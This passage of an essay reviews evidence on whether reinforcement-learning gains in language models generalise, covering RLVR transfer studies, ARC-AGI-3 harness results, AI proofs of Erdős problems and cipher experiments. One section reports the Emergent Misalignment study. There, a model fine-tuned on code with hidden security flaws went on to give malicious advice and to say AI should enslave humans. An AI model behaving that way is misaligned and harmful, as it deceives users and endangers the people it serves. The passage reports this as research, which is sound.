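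Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the base model, allowing 1,024 attempts at each test problem. After training, the number of problems solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on the 2024 AIME and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 AIME. We can conclude little from differences of two problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, the base model answered 100% of questions correctly at least once and the trained model 97%, but random guessing would reach 99% with 16 attempts.

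The change was larger on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes on a grid. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think such gains mostly appear where the base model rarely succeeds, and they cite earlier work in which longer training also widened the range of problems a model could solve. RLVR therefore does not always cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

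Cheng and colleagues also examined how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after training. The average number of different strategies it used in 16 attempts at a problem fell from about 3.2 to 2.7. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same problem. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. This doesn't show that binary search was new to the model, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be absent from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

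They propose a theory of how such shifts in strategy carry over to other problems. Let $\pi_0(z\mid x)$ be the probability that the model picks strategy $z$ for training problem $x$ at the start, and $\pi_t(z\mid x)$ the probability after training. For a single training problem, the probabilities on another problem $x'$ become

$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

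where $c$ measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's representation. Suppose the model can either derive an answer or search for it by trial and error, and training raises the probability of deriving from 20% to 80% on $x$. If $c$ is 0.5 and $x'$ also started at 20%, deriving rises to 50% there. This helps if $x'$ calls for derivation. If it calls for a search, the model has become worse at $x'$ by getting better at $x$.

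The theory assumes a fixed stock of strategies, so it can't show that training never creates new ones. It does show that a model can get better or worse in other fields without learning a new strategy. The reductionists may be right that RLVR mostly selects from what pretraining supplied, but its benefits could still extend beyond the training tasks. In practice, going from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to nine times in ten may matter as much as gaining a new ability, particularly if nobody can tell which attempt is right.

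### OMEGA's three kinds of generalisation

Even within mathematics, the effect of training depends on what the model has to carry over to new problems. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases, using training and test problems generated from 40 templates.

In exploratory generalisation, the same method has to work on a more complex problem, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides after training on figures with eight. In compositional generalisation, the model must combine two skills that it learned separately. For example, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

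$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4-3x^2-4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$. Transformative generalisation requires a different approach from the one the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned to count words by listing cases is asked how many words of length $n$ one can spell with $n-1$ copies each of three letters. Listing cases becomes unwieldy, but it is simple to subtract the impossible words from the total. With unlimited copies there would be $3^n$ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times are impossible, which leaves $3^n-3$.

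Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems for each setting. Exploratory generalisation was often good. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from a starting point of 30% by 61 points at the trained levels of difficulty and by 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3% even when training included every level below it. In almost all the compositional tests, the model learned both skills but failed to combine them. Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings, and training lowered it in one setting where the untrained model had done unusually well.

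The model was small and the training short, so the results don't rule out larger runs doing better. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also provides evidence that models can learn to combine skills. It used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unseen structures, although some structures remained difficult. Every Countdown problem requires combining steps, whereas OMEGA's compositional training contained no examples of combining the two skills. A model may need some practice at combining skills before it can combine new ones.

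A more recent experiment shows that a method can fail to carry over even when the model uses it well. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find inputs that would make a function produce a given output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. Given the output 12, the model might answer 12 and 67, which both produce it. It could derive these inputs digit by digit, or guess whole strings and check them.

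On functions it had not seen in training, the model got about 90% right and mostly derived its answers. This high score did not predict its performance on functions whose outputs differed in length from their inputs. It got 6% of those right, often abandoning derivation and guessing strings until it ran out of space. Half the training problems were then replaced with functions that have exactly one input for each output. These were less like the test, which asked for several inputs, but they made derivation more rewarding. The model then used derivation almost twice as often on the harder tests and did much better, while its accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed about the same. Training on one kind of task therefore improved performance on another through a shared strategy, as the optimists predict.

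### From mathematics to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere, and those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by imitation. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone with each method. On a test of following instructions, the version trained to imitate solutions fell from 69% to 42%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 70%.

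Cheng and colleagues later trained the same base model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the mathematics problems from that study. The table gives scores in per cent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
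| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (detecting false claims) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

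Both studies found that Qwen got better at programming, science and planning after training only on mathematics. But the most impressive result in the table, Huan and colleagues' 55-point gain in planning, is probably misleading. They measured a starting score of 10.7%, while Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same untrained model. Most of that difference must come from how the two groups ran the test or read the answers. With Cheng and colleagues' starting score, Qwen's average on Huan and colleagues' four programming, science, planning and healthcare tests rises from 41% to 51%, instead of from 30% to 51%.

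Gemma got slightly worse at most of the other tasks. It had also improved little in mathematics, so there wasn't much to transfer. Unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, it had already gone through post-training, so part of Qwen's progress on those tasks may have come from learning to give complete answers in the expected form.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tried to separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting. It trained a model to find counterexamples, then tested it on GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly. Accuracy rose from 83% to 88% with RLVR and stayed at about 82% with imitation alone. The RLVR gain is small, but it is better evidence that reasoning transferred than a large gain would be in a model that had been losing marks for formatting.

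Training in mathematics also seems to transfer unusually well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared training in mathematics, programming, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. Training in mathematics improved results in all the other fields, whereas training on SQL made the result for mathematics slightly worse. The comparison uses statistical guarantees, which can change differently from measured accuracy. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), reports strong transfer between mathematics, programming and science, which it attributes to how common they are in pretraining data, and little transfer from abstract logic, which is rarer there. If that is right, the gains from RLVR transfer most between fields that pretraining has already covered well.

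### Tasks that no program can check

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the decisive case. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and another on 5,000 chat prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences scoring each whole response. A separate language model then judged both copies' answers to open-ended requests.

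| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 61.2% |

Mathematical training made the model much better at open-ended requests, but this may not mean that its reasoning improved more broadly. The model started as a base model that had never learned to hold a conversation, so it could gain a lot just by learning to answer the question and stop. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored about the same. If broader reasoning had caused the gain, we would expect more and broader training to increase it.

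The copy trained on chat also improved almost as much in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, without seeing any reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give sound reasoning higher scores. They also found that most of the gain on checkable tasks came within the first 1,000 prompts. Both results fit the view that a short period of reinforcement learning brings out abilities from pretraining, whatever the training tasks. They are harder to explain if the model acquires mathematical skill from the problems themselves.

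Leading developers run reinforcement learning on a far larger scale and have the best evidence, but their public reports seldom isolate transfer. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning, but according to Cheng and colleagues, the gains were in training scores. When a developer trains a model on hundreds of kinds of tasks, better results in law could come from legal questions in the training data rather than from transfer.

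Cheng and colleagues tested whether transfer grows predictably. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. The curves predicted later scores well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning. Forecasters who extrapolate from the trained tasks to other tasks should therefore allow for much more uncertainty.

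### Insecure code and bad behaviour elsewhere

Narrow training sometimes has wide effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

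Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the flawed code was the same, the model must have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

This refutes the idea that training affects a model only on inputs like the training data, but it is much weaker evidence that skills spread in the same way. GPT-4o's pretraining data included many malicious characters, and the fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to act like one, much as other training connected "City 50337" with what GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally dubious characters and helped control the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid the effect.

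A model can also express malice in its answer to almost any question without being accurate, whereas a model that applies mathematical habits to a contract still needs to know the law and get the details right. Bad behaviour was more common when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code, so similarity to the training data still mattered. For safety, this means developers can't assume that narrow training will have only narrow side effects. For forecasts of ability, the case shows that training can change which existing tendencies a model expresses, which is also the most common explanation of what RLVR does.

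### An experiment that could decide

Transfer to somewhat harder problems of the same kind is well established, though it often disappears as difficulty increases. There is also good evidence that mathematical training helps Qwen models with programming and science, but less evidence that it helps other models. The ability to combine separately trained skills seems to depend on whether a model has practised combining skills of any kind. Nobody has clearly shown that RLVR in one field produces new strategies in another, or that it improves judgement on uncheckable tasks beyond what a model gains from learning to answer properly.

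A decisive experiment would start with an open model that already converses well, so that better formatting could not explain any gains. Researchers would choose a field that experts can judge but programs can't, such as drafting contracts, and remove it from all later training. Using equal computing power, they would train separate copies of the model on one, ten and a hundred kinds of tasks from other fields that programs can check. They would train another copy on easy tasks that reward only clear and complete answers. Lawyers would compare the contracts without knowing which copy wrote them.

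If the optimists are right, the contracts should keep improving as training becomes more varied, whereas if the reductionists are right, none of the copies should do much better than the one trained on easy tasks. To test whether any improvement was a new ability, the researchers could add problems for which the original model never produced a sound argument in thousands of attempts. The training would have to be long enough to resemble what leading developers do, so most academic groups could not afford the experiment.

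## Whether models can solve new problems

Outsiders can't control what the leading models train on, but they can test these models on problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data. Some researchers invent puzzles with new rules, and others use unsolved mathematics problems. In both cases, it matters what is new, because a problem with an unknown answer can still closely resemble problems in the training data.

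### What is new in each ARC test

François Chollet published his first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Each test puzzle has its own new rule, but the format and the basic ideas behind the rules, such as objects, counting and symmetry, are the same as in hundreds of public practice puzzles.

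ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has rules that combine more ideas, so what is new is mostly how the ideas are combined. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, says the aim is to measure whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure. Within a game, though, the levels build on each other. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game in the preview version had 8 to 10 levels, each adding new mechanics.

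Most systems scored below 20% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 for five years, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In 2024, the best competition entry, by the team MindsAI, scored 55.5%. The team trained its model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles, and the model trained briefly on the examples in each test puzzle before answering. Its score therefore reflected both practice on similar puzzles and adaptation to each new one. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing, after training on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% under tight limits on computing, and commercial models have since scored much higher.

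### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried GPT-6 Astra on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games. It used two harnesses, which are programs that show the game to the model and carry out its moves. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and condenses the history when the conversation gets long.

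| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games were the same, so the gap can't come from how familiar the games were. Astra mostly needed a better record of its own reasoning, but someone who saw only the Standard result might have concluded that it can't cope with many unfamiliar games. A model can fail on a new problem for reasons other than an inability to generalise.

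ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

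### Adaptation or practice

Optimists think Astra adapts to games it has never seen. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used this to plan its moves. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, it wrote a program for the maze game, added rules for combat and patrols as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened. Retrieving a stored solution seems unlikely to explain this behaviour.

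However, Astra may have trained on many similar games. A developer can generate thousands of them, and a program can check who wins, so they suit RLVR. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that earlier ARC tests became open to overfitting as training data increasingly targeted them. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in the puzzles to the right ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini had evidently learned about the format, but it may not have seen the test puzzles. OpenAI's public summary of the training data is too general to show whether Astra trained on similar games.

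Astra's efficiency doesn't settle whether it can solve new problems. With the Provider Adapter, it used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. But ARC Prize had not picked those people for their experience with puzzles, and they tried only about nine games in a session. Someone who had played thousands of such games might also need half as many actions.

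Both readings could be true, because practice on many games may teach a general method for working out games. The question would then be what other kinds of problems the method works on. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. A useful next test would include random events, or opponents who change their strategy.

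Before Astra, most people would have counted these games as out-of-distribution, since each has its own mechanics and goal. Anyone who now calls them in-distribution needs evidence about what Astra trained on, and its success isn't such evidence.

### Erdős problems by budget

A puzzle designer always knows the solution, but nobody knows the solution to an open problem in mathematics. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, posed hundreds of them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned 68 of the ones still open in August 2026 into a benchmark for the research institute Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most difficult and interesting. (Strictly, they are 68 conjectures from 65 problems.)

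A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. Astra also solved a third in that run, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over budget. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in all, Astra solved five.

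| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | First impressions of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how small the numbers in a set can be if all its subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Linear algebra, which Bloom found more natural in terms of lattices |
| 74: colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Elementary |
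| 126: the primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Elementary and reasonably short |
| 548: which trees a graph must contain | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | The hardest of the five |

Astra's success seems to have depended more on the problem than on luck. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, but it solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts. Some of those failures may have been in writing the Lean code. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

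*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cut-off later than June, so they could not have learned these solutions in training.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known results

Reductionists such as Howard can reply that a proof of this kind recombines closely related results. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's spectrum, where a model at one end reproduces a solution from its training data and, towards the other, combines known results and techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research.

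AI results on Erdős problems range from finding published solutions to solving famous open problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found published solutions that Bloom's website didn't list, which is useful but is retrieval. Bloom says that many of the problems AI systems have actually solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems that mathematicians had written many papers about, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed.

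Problem 548 is a good test of the mash-up claim because its proof is short. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that if $n$ is at least $k$, a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points. With $k=4$, for example, a group of $n$ people with more than $n$ friendships must include someone with at least three friends, and also a chain of four people in which each person is friends with the next.

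Astra's proof puts the points in every possible order. For each order, it counts the points that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has $m$ edges, the total over all orders is $2m(n-1)!$. An argument by induction shows that, for any tree with $k$ points,

$$2m(n-1)! \;\le\; C + (k-2)\,n!$$

where $C$ counts only the cases in which a copy of the tree, starting at the first point, appears by the time the order reaches the point being counted. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, $C$ is zero. Dividing by $2(n-1)!$ then gives

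$$m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

so a graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

Counting orders and using induction are standard techniques, so the proof recombines known parts. But mathematicians knew these techniques too, and had proved only special cases in more than 60 years. If related results had made the answer obvious, somebody would probably have noticed. The proof is a "mash-up" in the sense that most human mathematics is. Several groups often solve an old problem at about the same time because the last idea they needed has just appeared.

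Two other features of Astra's results are hard to explain by retrieval. On a first look, its four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments. A model that had found a forgotten proof in its data would probably repeat that proof. Astra also disproved two conjectures. For problem 74, Erdős and his co-authors had suspected the opposite of what Astra proved, so Astra didn't just follow the opinion in the literature.

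This doesn't establish that the proofs contain major new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famously hard problem, and that experts can need time to tell such a change from a major new idea. They haven't yet worked out how the proof of problem 571 relates to the substantial earlier work on that problem.

The statements of these problems appeared throughout the training data, as did many partial results. The problems were in-distribution by topic and, like any provable theorem, by recombination. But the data did not pair them with their solutions. Before September 2026, a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture would have been a fair example of something a system limited to its training data could not produce. A reductionist who now says the proof was always within reach should also be able to say which unsolved problems are within reach.

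### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They came from a model that OpenAI had not released or named. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If all 372 problems were among those 4,000, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems it gave the model.

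That rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the prompts or the problems on which the model failed. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised that the mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A model that picks its own problems may pick ones close to what it can already do. Bloom's 68 problems don't have this weakness, because he chose them in advance.

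About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs when Infobae reported on them in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

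Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow, came with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code didn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Outsiders can't resolve such a dispute if they can't see what went into a model, and a result may depend on unpublished ideas.

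On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The Lean proof is public. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are studying it, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they don't want their involvement to count as certification. Another result, a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics, was still unpublished in November, so it isn't yet evidence about generalisation.

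### Questions with unpublished answers

In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems from their own research whose proofs they had never published. The problems are therefore known to be solvable, but a model can't have memorised their solutions. OpenAI attempted the first ten in February 2026. After hearing from experts, it considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct and withdrew its claim to a sixth, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. However, OpenAI's staff sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments.

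For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and that 7 of the 10 problems got at least one passing grade. This is good evidence that the systems can go beyond proofs they have seen. But the problems had short proofs, so they may have been closer to known results than Bloom's problems were.

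Agents did worse on more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions from machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but the contrast with First Proof is suggestive, because machine learning is a familiar subject for these models and the answers were unpublished in both projects. A mathematical problem comes with a precise statement of what would solve it, whereas a researcher with an open-ended question also has to decide which experiments would answer it and when the evidence is good enough. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve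 problems but not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

### Models that know nothing after a given date

The cleanest test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and then see whether it can make discoveries that people made later. For example, a model trained on text up to 1904 could be tested on whether it can arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. If it did, the answer could not have been in its training data. Epoch's tests work this way on a small scale, since the models' training data ended before anyone had solved the problems.

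The historical version is much harder to run. Old books survive in later editions, whose modern introductions and footnotes can leak knowledge of the discovery into the training data. The prompt can also give away the idea. A physicist in 1904 had to suspect that the notion of simultaneous events was flawed, and an examiner who asks about simultaneity has already supplied that suspicion.

The main difficulty is the shortage of text. The Ranke-4B models, which historians and economists released in late 2025, have cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, whereas some recent models were trained on more than 10 trillion. Their developers built them for research on the past rather than to test discovery. If such a model failed to derive relativity, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak, and most physicists of the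 time failed too, so only a success would tell us much. No published experiment seems to have shown a historical model making a major discovery from after its cut-off date.

### Tasks that are only slightly unfamiliar

Tasks that are easy for people and differ from familiar ones in one small respect would be a more informative test of the limits of generalisation than great discoveries, which almost no one makes. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested models on letter puzzles of this kind. In the ordinary version, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "bcd" should become "bce". In the altered version, the alphabet has a different order. If "e" and "m" have swapped places, for instance, the right answer is "bcm". People did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the ordinary ones, but the GPT models of the time did clearly worse. Other researchers replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if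 it could run code to count positions in the alphabet, and argued that its weakness was therefore in counting rather than in seeing the analogy.

Researchers could build a whole benchmark in this way, swapping one pair of letters, then five, then the entire alphabet. They would set each item's distance from familiar material before seeing any answers, and could use thousands of easily generated items to measure precisely how accuracy changes with distance. A model that follows the changed rule as a general procedure should lose little accuracy as more letters move, while one that relies on the usual alphabet should make errors that match the answers the usual alphabet would give.

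Developers could train models on shuffled alphabets, so examiners would have to keep inventing other kinds of small changes, such as an alphabet in which A follows Z or one without vowels.

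## Whether failures can be predicted from the training data

In a test with shuffled alphabets, the examiner decides how unfamiliar each item is before any model answers it. Most everyday evidence for the reductionist view lacks this safeguard, because the user infers from a model's failure that the request was outside the training distribution.

### Explaining failures afterwards

Reductionists usually concede that a model can combine things that never occurred together in any training text, as Claude did when it wrote a C compiler in Rust. But if "inside the distribution" covers everything people have written and everything that can be made by recombining it, however abstractly, it is hard to name anything outside. Reductionists can then label any task a model succeeds at as inside the distribution and any task it fails at as outside. These labels explain the results only if reductionists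 can predict which tasks will fail.

This objection weakens Howard's evidence from his own research, but it doesn't show that the reductionists are wrong. They could rank tasks by how rare they are in the training data and predict that accuracy will be lower on rarer tasks.

Some people who program with language models every day think failures usually come from missing context. A model starts each conversation without information about what the user is working on, has already tried or already understands. It serves many kinds of user, so it has to rely on assumptions, and it often gives a good answer to a slightly different question. Even a vacuous reply to a research question may be what a less attentive reader would have liked. These programmers report much better results after a long, careful briefing. They also find that agents left to gather their own context often do it badly, which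 makes all their later work worse.

The missing-context explanation can be just as hard to disprove, because one can say after any failure that the briefing left something out. Writing the briefing may also be a large part of solving the problem.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would pair tasks that need the same steps, one common in training data and one rare, and test models on each with a short prompt and a full one. The full prompt would define every term and say what counts as success, but it would not explain the method. The prompt used to solve SCAN's length split included the rules, so it provided the method as well as context. If failures come from missing context, the full prompt should remove most of them on both tasks. If they come from a lack of training data, the rare task should remain harder even with the full prompt.

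GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which supports the missing-context explanation in this one case. The best evidence for the other explanation comes from ciphers.

### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would fail from the fact that developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They expected the models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity, and worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. They expected improbable questions to reduce accuracy too, but by less.

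The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the last factor should make no difference. But a model that decodes imperfectly will give some probability to several outputs. Suppose the correct decoding is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the coded letters alone make "code" ten times as likely as "come". If "come" is a hundred times as common in such a sentence, the model will favour "come" by ten to one.

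The ciphers in the experiment replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. There are 25 such ciphers, and decoding each takes the same steps. Three are much more common online than the rest. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts, it got less than 3% right.

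The difficulty of the task can't explain why GPT-4 is so much less accurate with a shift of 2 than with shifts of 1 and 3. Missing context is also a poor explanation, because the prompt named the shift and included an example sentence and its coded version. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this and other pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
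| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

McCoy and colleagues used number sorting as a control for alphabetical sorting. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy, so sorting backwards isn't difficult in itself.

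They also predicted particular mistakes. They encoded sentences in which one word was grammatical but odd, such as "a very beige responsibility", and expected the models to replace that word with a likelier one when decoding. GPT-4 decoded this phrase as "a very big responsibility". Both models gave the likelier word more often than the correct one. This is better evidence than a low score, since most other explanations of failure wouldn't predict which wrong answer a model gives.

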